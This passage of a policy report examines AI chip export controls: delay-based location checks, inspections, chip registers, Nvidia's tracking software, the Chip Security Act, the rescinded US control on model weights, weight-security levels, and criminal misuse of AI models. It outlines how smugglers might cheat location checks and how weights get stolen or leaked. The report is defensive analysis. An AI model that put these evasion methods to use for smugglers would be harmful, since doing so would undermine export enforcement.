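| Comparing declared use with line of business | Use | Auditor | Low |
| Audits of computing supplied by cloud companies | Use | Cloud company, reporting to BIS or an auditor | Medium |

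The ratings are the authors' judgement, not test results. "High" means state-linked buyers, companies that buy through fronts, and professional brokers would find a method hard to evade. The authors did not consider groups that want a few chips for themselves.

BIS would need to accredit the auditors in the table, but it has no system for doing so. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, nearly double its 2026 budget, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough. They therefore prefer methods that private companies can carry out. This saves public money, though an exporter that checks its own customers has a commercial reason to find nothing wrong.

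### Measuring distance by signal delay

Some recent AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that lets them prove their identity. A delay check combines this key with the fact that no signal can travel faster than light:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends back the result.
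3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

Because the number is new each time, a smuggler cannot record an old reply and play it back.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

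A round trip of 10 milliseconds between a chip and a server means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away.

The real distance is usually much shorter than the maximum, because cables take detours, network equipment delays traffic, and the chip needs time to sign the number. Every millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the maximum. A reply after 30 milliseconds gives a maximum of 3,000 km, so it could come from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, or from a data centre just across the Malaysian border with a slow connection. A slow reply therefore doesn't show that the chip is in China, though a fast enough reply can rule that out.

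Using several servers can narrow the area. A chip that responds within 10 milliseconds to servers in both Bangkok and Singapore, which are about 1,400 km apart, must be within 1,000 km of both cities. That area is still nearly 600 km wide and 1,400 km long, and includes parts of Thailand, Malaysia and Vietnam. This is precise enough to show that the chip is not in China, but not to identify the building it is in.

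The method is cheap. Using figures from earlier work by Brass and Aarne, Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware (the chip's built-in software) would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At $35,000 a chip, roughly the price in the Lui case, even the higher annual figure would buy about 360 chips. Engineers have already made a rudimentary version work on Nvidia's H100.

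### How to cheat a delay check

A smuggler with chips in Shanghai couldn't make them appear to be in Malaysia by passing the messages through an ordinary computer there, because the signal would still have to travel to Shanghai and back.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre and other fast connections could make a chip seem closer than it is. This is a real danger if the server calculates distance from ordinary internet speeds, but much less of one if it uses the physical limit, as in the calculation above. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a very cautious operator would treat a 10-millisecond round trip as a distance of up to 1,500 km, which still excludes mainland China.

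Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call key theft the main security problem with location checks, because anyone who has a chip's key can answer on its behalf from somewhere else. They think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on the method. They were considering well-resourced states, and an ordinary broker would find the attack much harder. He would also have to repeat it on every chip, unless he found a flaw that exposed all the keys. An attacker who took control of a landmark server could falsify the response times directly.

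A chip in a crate or switched off cannot reply to a delay check. Most of the alleged smuggling took place before anyone had installed the servers at their declared destination, so a delay check would not have revealed it as it happened. It could have raised an alarm some weeks later, when the chips failed to report, but only if someone had a list of the chips expected to report. Avellar and Grunewald's rating of "high" seems generous for the delay check alone, and they recommend combining it with a register and inspections.

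### Inspections and return requests

An inspector can identify the building the chips are in, which a delay check cannot. Inspectors compare serial numbers with the exporter's records, but the replicas in the Supermicro case allegedly had the right labels. Avellar and Grunewald add that, according to the indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. They recommend verifying the identity of company representatives in advance, testing whether the equipment works and checking labels for tampering. The strongest check is to have a powered-on chip prove its identity with its key, which a replica could not do.

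Inspection counts can be uncertain because inspectors can only count chips at the sites they know about. The best-documented large count is Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia at first found only about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips, and reached its later, almost complete total only after visiting more warehouses. Nvidia has not said how many chips were in those warehouses.

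International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors had the same problem in Iraq. Their early system focused on declared nuclear sites and missed a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to consider everything it knew about a country, and Avellar and Grunewald think BIS should likewise consider chip inspections alongside its other information.

Video inspections cost less than site visits but are easier to fake. AI could replace the live feed with a generated one, so the auditor might ask staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Placing fixed cameras in view of one another would make it harder to cover one unnoticed.

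BIS could pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office for inspection, instead of sending an inspector to the chips. An owner who had sold them to China would struggle to get them back in time. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a chip with a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

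Proponents argue that asking owners to return randomly chosen chips would be a small burden because data centres already replace faulty ones. One study of 1,056 A100s and H100s found that operators replaced about 0.45% a year. But the burden depends on how small a loss BIS wants to detect. Suppose 100 chips are missing from a data centre that should have 10,000. A random request for 300 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time, but 300 is more than six times the 45 chips the site would normally replace in a year. A request for ten would be far less disruptive, but would include a missing chip only about 10% of the time. Return requests could therefore detect the loss of a large part of a shipment with little disruption, but detecting small losses would require many more returns.

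### Registers and resale reports

Return requests, inspections and delay checks work better with a register of who owns each chip and where it should be. BIS doesn't have one, and its licence applications and export filings record shipments but not which chips are in a building today. US record-keeping rules don't generally require inventory logs, although data centres with a special BIS approval must keep them and report twice a year.

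Keeping a register up to date would require a report after every resale. Nvidia sells through server makers and a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. An American exporter is not normally liable for what a reseller does later, unless it knew that the reseller planned to divert the chips. BIS may need help from foreign governments to see the resellers' records. Brokers can also report false sales as easily as they can invent end users.

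No country has a complete chip register that researchers could check for accuracy, but attempts to trace chips through trade records give some idea of how hard tracking is. C4ADS, a non-profit research group, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified Nvidia chips worth $13.4 million moving along suspect routes in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That is a tiny fraction of what prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case alone.

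A register with false entries would still be useful alongside other checks. If a broker reported 500 chips at an address in Kuala Lumpur, an inspector could go there, and BIS could ask for one of the chips. The broker would have to keep his story consistent for years, whereas now he often has to deceive only the seller.

### Checking users and uses

A location check doesn't show who is using a chip or what for. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters collect the names of a customer's owners, directors and subsidiaries, and screen them against US restriction lists with commercial software. Independent auditors could then confirm that the exporter had done this properly. These checks are useful before a sale, but they depend on the quality of the software's data and don't show who controls the chips a year later.

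An auditor could also compare a customer's declared use with its line of business. An online liquor shop that orders hundreds of servers, for example, should raise questions. But a sophisticated buyer can set up or acquire a company with a plausible need for the chips, which is why Avellar and Grunewald rate this method "low".

For rented chips, the cloud company has records of what each customer used. It can estimate the total with a simple formula:

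operations performed = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

A customer that ran 800 H100s for 30 days at 40% utilization, meaning 40% of the chips' peak rate, would perform about 8.2 × 10²³ operations. To catch a customer that divides its work among several providers, cloud companies would have to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

Avellar and Grunewald wrote before the November 2026 rule on remote access, which limits how many chips restricted companies can use at once rather than how many operations they perform. An auditor enforcing the rule would therefore need the logs showing which chips each customer had, not just the total.

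### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia was working on location software while the chip industry was telling Congress that tracking might not be feasible. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes an optional program that estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, and was looking at ways to support older chips such as the H100 and A100.

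The resulting product, Fleet Intelligence, became available in May 2026, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). It is free. Customers install it on their servers, and it sends data on use, temperature, power and faults to an online dashboard. Most customers have good reason to want this monitoring even if they don't care about export controls.

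At first the program was voluntary. In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings publicity and preferred access to chips. But Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer, and that the company had not said whether existing partners would have to enrol.

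On 30 November, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in Congress, Nvidia extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that customers will use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and that Nvidia will keep inspecting sites after delivery. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) adds that the changes also affect Nvidia's sales partners with business in Malaysia and Singapore.

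The software covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, fewer than Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for companies that refuse to use it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

The main weakness is that the customer installs the program, so a company that has sent its chips to China can leave it off those machines. The missing reports would raise suspicion only if Nvidia compared the number of chips reporting with the number it had sold and investigated the difference. If Nvidia is willing to lose sales, it has strong leverage over neoclouds, which need its next generation of chips, but not over a broker who plans to disappear after one large order.

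### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon turn some of these ideas into law. The original Chip Security Act would have given the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on exported chips (Representative Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text 42–0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy legislative tracker, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

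Huizenga (2026) offered a later version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to the House defence bill. This version is slower and more flexible. The Commerce Department would have to report to Congress on suitable methods within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. After that, advanced data-centre chips sent to or moved within a foreign country would need a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether someone has diverted them to a country of concern.

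The definition of this mechanism includes periodic inspections and statements by reliable companies that all their chips are accounted for, as well as delay checks, so the department could carry out the Act without any tracking software. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, described it as a way to tag every chip that leaves the United States, but the June text does not require this.

The Act would also let the department:

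- keep a record of each chip's location and current end user;
- make designers, sellers and distributors supply the information for this record;
- require companies to report chips whose location they can't confirm, or that show signs of tampering;
- vary the requirements by region and by company.

The record could become the register that Avellar and Grunewald want, but the department would not have to create it. The department could also waive the Act's requirements if it gave Congress 30 days' notice, found that the requirements unduly harmed American competitiveness, and met other conditions.

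The Act has advanced as part of the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July that the Senate's version would include it. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the administration had discussed the Act and two related bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that by 4 December the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed had approved adding all three bills to the final package with minimal changes. Congress had not yet passed the package, so the Act was not law.

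### Objections to tracking

Nvidia's main public objection has been about security. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could find and use them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). This is a good argument against a remote off switch, since a hacker who learned to operate it could shut down a hospital's or a bank's computers.

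This argument is much weaker against a delay check, which only requires the chip to sign a number. Security specialists cited by TRT World believe designers can add location verification without compromising the chip or the customer's confidential data. Any new function could still contain a flaw, and this one would run on a very large number of machines. The June text of the Act requires the department to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it develops stronger mechanisms.

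Foreign customers may not trust these assurances. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, though the company denies there are any. Customers in friendly countries could also be uneasy about a US government record of where their computers are and who uses them. They might buy Chinese chips instead, or threaten to when bargaining.

Supporters can answer that a delay check reveals little. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of its advantages over inspections, since the check needs no access to the building and may reveal only a chip's general location. But the check is fully effective only with a register, which contains much more sensitive information. The Act's protection against kill switches is also limited. The June text says that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing (which stops a chip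 from working outside a set area) or changes to hardware, but it does not forbid the Secretary to seek these under another law.

The industry also complained that tracking was untested and perhaps technically impossible. Nvidia undermined this complaint when it told its own customers to use tracking software. The published accounts describe the software's normal operation, not a test against smugglers, so it is unclear how reliable the software is when an owner tries to deceive it.

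New requirements would also come too late for many chips. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Rented chips outside China could still receive a software update, and Nvidia could refuse further sales to an owner who didn't install it. Smuggled chips already in China probably can't be tracked, since their owners have no reason to cooperate. Results would therefore probably be slow, but data centres replace their chips as better ones appear, so tracking new sales would gradually cover more of the computing power that matters.

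### Large clusters and small purchases

Large clusters are easier to account for because they need so much electricity. The Bangkok company in the Supermicro case reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald calculates that these would have needed more than 100 megawatts, when Thailand's data centres had only a few hundred megawatts in total. Anyone who had compared the orders with that capacity would have had good reason to ask where the company planned to run the servers.

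Eight H100s fit in one server and have a combined rated power of 5.6 kilowatts, about as much as two electric kettles. An ordinary office could run them with suitable wiring and cooling. Random checks would probably miss the loss of so few chips. If eight were missing from a data centre with 10,000, the request for 300 chips described above would include at least one of them only about a fifth of the time. The operator could also plausibly say that it had lost or scrapped them.

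A state could hide a large project by dividing it among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart expect this to become easier with improvements in distributed training, which uses computers in different places to train a single model. A group of sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might then do the work of one huge data centre. This is partly why Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden data centres. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could at least begin with an accurate count.

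Location checks would not help against a group that buys chips for its own use in its home country. If a group in Germany bought a server from a local dealer, the checks would correctly show that the chips were in Germany. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of computing power, and that determined actors might get enough domestically.

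## The United States control on model weights, 2025 to 2026

A group that owns a server still needs a model to run on it. If the developer keeps the weights secret, the group has to steal them or get them from an insider. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the first export control on model weights, under ECCN 4E091. BIS never enforced the control and removed it in November 2026. The control never covered published models, which are the easiest for a small group to get.

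### Which models the control covered

ECCN 4E091 applied to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that BIS treated training computation as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. A developer can calculate this number before anyone tests the model, whereas tests of ability are disputed among experts and go out of date.

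An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit rate performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10,000 of them would need about 290 days to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 758 H100s, enough to exceed the limit in the 2026 rule on remote access, would need more than ten years. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the threshold at roughly double the training computation of the most advanced models of the time. If that is right, the control covered no existing model when BIS published it and was meant for the next generation.

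Exporters needed a licence to send the weights to any country, and BIS would presume denial for every application, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). This made the control broader than the chip rules, because an American developer would have needed a licence or an exception even to send the weights to an extremist group in Germany. The requirement added little protection in practice, because developers do not sell their most valuable files to strangers and a licence requirement does not stop theft.

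### How open models would have raised the bar

The control did not apply to the weights of published models, whatever their size. The rule's security guidelines for data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also did not "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". An American company could therefore put a model trained with 10²⁷ operations on a public website without a licence, but needed one to send the same file privately to a customer in Brazil.

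BIS also excluded closed models that were weaker than the best open one, even if their training exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Otherwise, an American company would have needed permission to export a model even though its foreign customer could download a better one for free.

Suppose a company trains one closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and a stronger one with 6 × 10²⁶. Both are controlled in January, when every open model is weaker. In June a Chinese developer publishes an open model that is better than the company's weaker model but worse than its stronger one. The weaker model is then no longer controlled, although it has not changed and the US government has made no decision. If open models always caught up after six months, every closed model would be controlled for about six months.

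Deciding which of two models is weaker is difficult. A closed model could be worse than an open one at most tasks but better at virology, and a comparison of general ability would then exempt the model that officials had most reason to worry about. Training computation is easier to compare, but it doesn't account for better methods and data. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published Kimi K2 in July 2025. The model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and uses about 32 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is only 3% of the threshold in ECCN 4E091, so the control would not have covered Kimi K2 even if Moonshot had kept the weights private and trained the model in the United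 States.

*The Open Weight Paradox* concludes that exemptions made the control "largely symbolic". This is fair if the aim was to keep capable models away from small groups, which could legally download Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek or Qwen models, but too harsh if the aim was to stop a foreign government or competitor from getting the best closed models a few months early.

### Storage conditions for partner countries

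American developers often keep copies of their weights in foreign data centres so that nearby customers get faster answers. BIS created a licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, that let them continue doing this in many places. It covered companies whose headquarters and any ultimate parent were in the United States or 18 partner countries, such as Britain, Japan and Germany. The weights could not go to Macau or Country Group D:5, and the facility storing them had to meet three sets of security requirements, which AGORA reproduces.

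The first set covered the building and its computers. Operators had to meet a demanding US government standard for cloud services and have an accredited outside assessor certify this every year. They also had to detect tampering, build server areas without windows, and have either guards on constant patrol or an intrusion alarm that brought a response within 15 minutes.

The personnel rules required operators to vet staff and run a programme against insider threats. A former employee of the Chinese government or army could not work unescorted in the data centre. Former employees of Chinese companies needed extra checks.

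The third set required operators to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used and to limit how much data could leave through each connection to the weights. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one that only answers users' questions.

This limit was strict. At about 32 kilobytes a second, hundreds of times slower than a home broadband connection, a 500-gigabyte file would leak out in six months. Eighty users reading answers at once would receive that much if each got 100 pieces of text a second, at about four bytes apiece. Almost any commercial service would therefore exceed the limit and need the restricted interface. The rule was meant to stop an intruder from disguising stolen weights as ordinary traffic.

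These requirements were probably the part of the control most useful against thieves, since they applied before a theft. But BIS gave exporters 365 days to meet them, compared with 120 days for the rest of the rule. By the later deadline, in January 2026, the agency had announced that it would not enforce the rule. The requirements also applied only to exports, so a developer that kept its weights in California did not have to meet them.

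### Weights trained abroad

A developer could have avoided a control that applied only within the United States by training its model in another country. BIS therefore added a foreign direct product rule for weights, which treated a data centre as a kind of factory. Closed weights above the threshold fell under US law if a foreign data centre had produced them with advanced chips or computers subject to US export controls, even if the developer was not American and used no American software.

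A company in Abu Dhabi that trained a large enough closed model on H100s would therefore have needed a US licence to send the weights to Paris, unless it qualified for an exception. The rule also covered foreign-made versions modified by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) or quantization (storing each number with fewer bits). Without this provision, a company could have claimed that a slightly altered copy was a new, uncontrolled model.

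AGORA's copy also contains a warning to cloud providers. If a customer headquartered outside the partner countries was training a model above the threshold, the provider was supposed to ask whether the customer would export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored this risked being treated as an accomplice to an illegal export.

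The control on model weights would have been very hard to enforce. US officials can learn from a manufacturer how many H100s it shipped to Abu Dhabi, but they have no comparable record of what a customer trained on them. To find out, they would need access to the data centre's logs or help from its operator or the local government. An inspector also cannot simply read the number of training operations off the finished weights.

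### Published, abandoned and removed

BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, five days before Donald Trump became president. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the requirements would have "stifled" American innovation. Morrison Foerster adds that industry and US allies had protested against the rule, though the tiers of countries for chip sales drew much more attention than the controls on model weights.

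The regulation stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations because a press release cannot repeal it. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule. If it was, the department should have submitted it to Congress, which could have voted to overturn it.

The GAO agreed with her on 12 May 2026. Its *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the press release met the legal definition of a rule and that no exception applied. According to Pillsbury, a US law firm, the GAO reasoned that an agency may decide not to pursue a particular offender, but that the department had suspended everyone's obligations by telling its staff not to enforce the rule against anyone. The GAO did not review the planned repeal because the department had not yet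 carried it out.

Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on weights, was still legally in effect. A company that had exported controlled weights since May 2025 had therefore arguably broken the law, even if it followed the government's public advice. The government can bring export cases up to five years after a violation, so Pillsbury told clients to keep checking their transactions against the rule. The risk of prosecution was probably small, because a company could show a court the department's announcement.

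BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricted remote access and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, noting that it had never been enforced. According to Holland & Knight, the rescission removed ECCN 4E091, along with the foreign direct product rule for weights and the licence exception with its storage conditions.

BIS now limits the computing power that Chinese companies can rent to train models, but it no longer has a dedicated control on the weights of finished models, even though a company that obtains the weights avoids the whole cost of training.

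### Controls that remain

Closed weights can still be subject to the EAR. In most cases no specific entry on the control list will cover them, so they fall into the residual category for ordinary commercial goods. Exporters can send these goods to most countries without a licence, but not to embargoed destinations or to parties on the Entity List and certain sanctions lists.

Catch-all controls also apply. SIPRI concludes that export controls already cover transfers of AI models for use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If an American biotechnology company knew that a customer wanted its private model to design a toxin weapon, it would need a licence to send the weights, regardless of how many operations were used to train the model. This could stop a sale to a terrorist group, but only if the group revealed its plans.

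A specialised model may fall under a control that was not written for model weights. For example, a licensing office could treat the weights of a model trained specifically to guide a missile as software specially designed for that missile. SIPRI suggests looking for evidence of this in the training data, because arms manufacturers often have their own data collected and labelled for a particular purpose. A general model trained on much of the internet would not usually count as specially designed, even if it could help a missile engineer.

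These controls generally do not apply to the weights of a published model. US law can still punish someone for knowingly helping a weapons programme to use such a model, though downloading the weights is not itself the offence.

People can also use a closed model without receiving its weights. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that making software available for download abroad counts as an export, but BIS has historically not counted it as an export when foreign users can only run the software on an American server. ECCN 4E091 likewise did not control ordinary access to a model's answers. This was defensible because a company can monitor its users and close their accounts, although a customer who collects enough answers can train an imitation of the model.

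### Why weights are hard to control

A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out. Inspectors cannot detect this theft by counting, which is how they look for missing centrifuges and chips. Counting can reveal stolen hardware because a smuggler who takes a server must either leave an empty space in the rack or build a replica to fill it.

A copy of the weights can also cross borders without passing through customs. A 500-gigabyte file takes a little over an hour to send on a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and it fits on an inexpensive drive. The Khan network needed ships, false end users and a port in Dubai to move its centrifuge parts, but it carried the drawings on compact disks. Weights are similarly easy to move, but unlike the drawings, they don't require a workshop to be useful.

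Once copies of model weights are circulating, they cannot be recalled. In February 2023 Meta released its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent legal demands to websites that hosted copies or tools for downloading them, but the files kept circulating. If those weights had been dangerous, refusing an export licence the following month would have been too late to contain them.

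In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model and said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a quantized version. Mistral had watermarked the file, which can help a company trace a leak but not retrieve the file.

In both cases people shared the weights freely, and no broker was buying for a state. There is no comparable public case of a terrorist group stealing weights. A broker has a much stronger motive to steal them than a terrorist group does, because a foreign competitor could pay millions for a model that would have cost it hundreds of millions to develop.

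### Security levels for weight storage

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND, identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to planting a flaw in a supplier's software. It proposed five security levels, each designed to stop a more capable attacker than the last.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Assumed budget for the attack |
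|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur, working for a few days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker, working for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or a capable insider | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading state agency on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

A well-run company with ordinary security might reach SL2. SL3 requires it to keep the weights in few places, sharply limit who can read them and plan for dishonest employees. SL5 would require isolated networks and specially designed hardware that developers cannot simply buy today.

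SL3 is the important level here because it covers most non-state actors. Aum Shinrikyo would have been hard to classify because it had far more than $1 million to spend and persuaded members to burgle a Mitsubishi factory, but had no known team of expert hackers.

Companies disclose only part of what they do to protect model weights. In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had adopted a stricter security standard for its strongest model, meant to stop criminal groups, terrorist organisations and most corporate spies, but not the most sophisticated state operations. One of its measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, as the BIS conditions would have done. Google DeepMind has used RAND's security levels to recommend how well developers should protect models with particular dangerous abilities.

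These commitments are voluntary, and outsiders have little means of checking them. Without ECCN 4E091, the United States has no general export rule that sets a minimum security standard for weights, so each company decides how much to spend on protecting them. Companies have a strong commercial reason to guard weights that cost so much to make. But a company bears only part of the harm if criminals use a stolen model, so it may spend less on security than the public would want.

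### One published model on one server

A group that uses a published model avoids all of these defences. Suppose a developer publishes a model with a trillion parameters and stores each one in 4 bits:

1,000,000,000,000 × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 500 gigabytes

An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 640 gigabytes. The weights fit, with 140 gigabytes left for the text the model is working on. At 16 bits per parameter, the same model would take 2,000 gigabytes and need at least four such servers. Storing the parameters less precisely reduces accuracy, though often not by much.

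A server with eight H100s has about 1% of the computing power at which the 2026 rule on remote access begins to apply. It would cost about $280,000 at the price in the Lui case. Renting one cost perhaps $400 to $600 a day in 2025, and a group could stop renting when it had finished.

Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single gaming graphics card, costing about $2,500, matched the leading models of six to twelve months earlier on the tests it chose. Chip controls may well keep a Chinese company from training a rival to the best American models, but they cannot stop a small group from running a published model on such a card.

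### How far behind open models are

Whether this matters depends on what the published models can do. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the overall leaders by about three months on average. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the gap at four to eight months. Both thought the gap had been larger in earlier years.

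The estimates differ partly because the measured lag depends on the tests. Developers may prepare their models for well-known public tests, which makes an open model look closer to the leaders than it is on unfamiliar tasks. Companies also hold back some closed models for months before releasing them, so comparing release dates understates their lead.

These figures indicate how much time a perfect control on closed weights could gain against a group willing to wait. If a closed model first became dangerously good at virology in January, and open models kept to these averages, a group could download a similar model between April and September without any theft. The control would only postpone the problem unless governments and companies used those months to act, for example by tightening checks on orders for synthetic DNA or fixing the software flaws that the new model can find.

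However, the lag depends on some developers choosing to publish models that are expensive to develop, and they could stop. A Chinese company that becomes a market leader may prefer to sell access, as most American leaders do.

### What criminals and terrorists have done

Criminals have used open models for several years. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot sold on hacking forums for writing fraudulent emails. Its seller claimed to have built it on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found that newer products under the same name used Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, and Grok, which the seller accessed through xAI's ordinary paid service.

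The more serious documented crimes involved closed models. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used Claude to break into at least 17 organisations, steal data and write ransom demands. The company found the activity in its own records and banned the accounts.

There is less evidence on terrorism. Police in Las Vegas said that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said that the answers repeated public information and included warnings. The FBI said that a man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had also asked an AI chat program about explosives. Both men acted largely alone, and people built bombs long before chatbots existed, so it is doubtful how much difference the answers made. Organised terrorist groups have mostly used AI for propaganda. Tech Against Terrorism,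 a non-profit, had collected more than 5,000 AI-generated items from extremist channels by November 2023.

These cases probably understate the misuse of open models. Anthropic could find the extortionist because he was using Anthropic's computers. If he had run an open model on his own server, no company would have had a record of his questions, and investigators would have had to seize the machine to learn about them.

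### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

The best direct evidence on biology comes from Hong, Kleinman, Mathiowetz and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or only the internet. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted practical tasks, including growing cells, that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

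Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but chance could plausibly explain even this difference. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

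The trial supports Danzig's account of Aum Shinrikyo, whose members could buy equipment and read instructions but lacked practical skill. Most beginners failed with or without AI. A chatbot can explain how to keep cells alive, but the user still has to notice when the dish has been contaminated.

But AI may still help small groups. The trial had only nine complete successes, too few to detect a moderate effect on the whole sequence. Participants worked alone for a few weeks, whereas Aum spent years and had a trained chemist and a doctor. The trial also did not examine people who already have some training, who may gain more because they know which questions to ask and can recognise a bad answer.

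The models were also from mid-2025. If open models trail closed ones by less than a year, a group could download one at least as capable by late 2026, and no company would be able to refuse its questions. There is little public evidence on how much the newer models help beginners in a real laboratory.

### The case for open release

Supporters of open release argue that researchers need the weights to study how a model works, find its faults and test ways of making it safer. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Small businesses and poorer countries can build on a model they could not afford to train. Open release also reduces the control that a few large companies have over the technology.

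*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that critics should measure marginal risk, the extra harm an open model makes possible beyond what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and closed models. It found that most studies of misuse had not made this comparison. The biology trial made it and found no clear difference. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open models instead of restricting them, because it considered the evidence insufficient.

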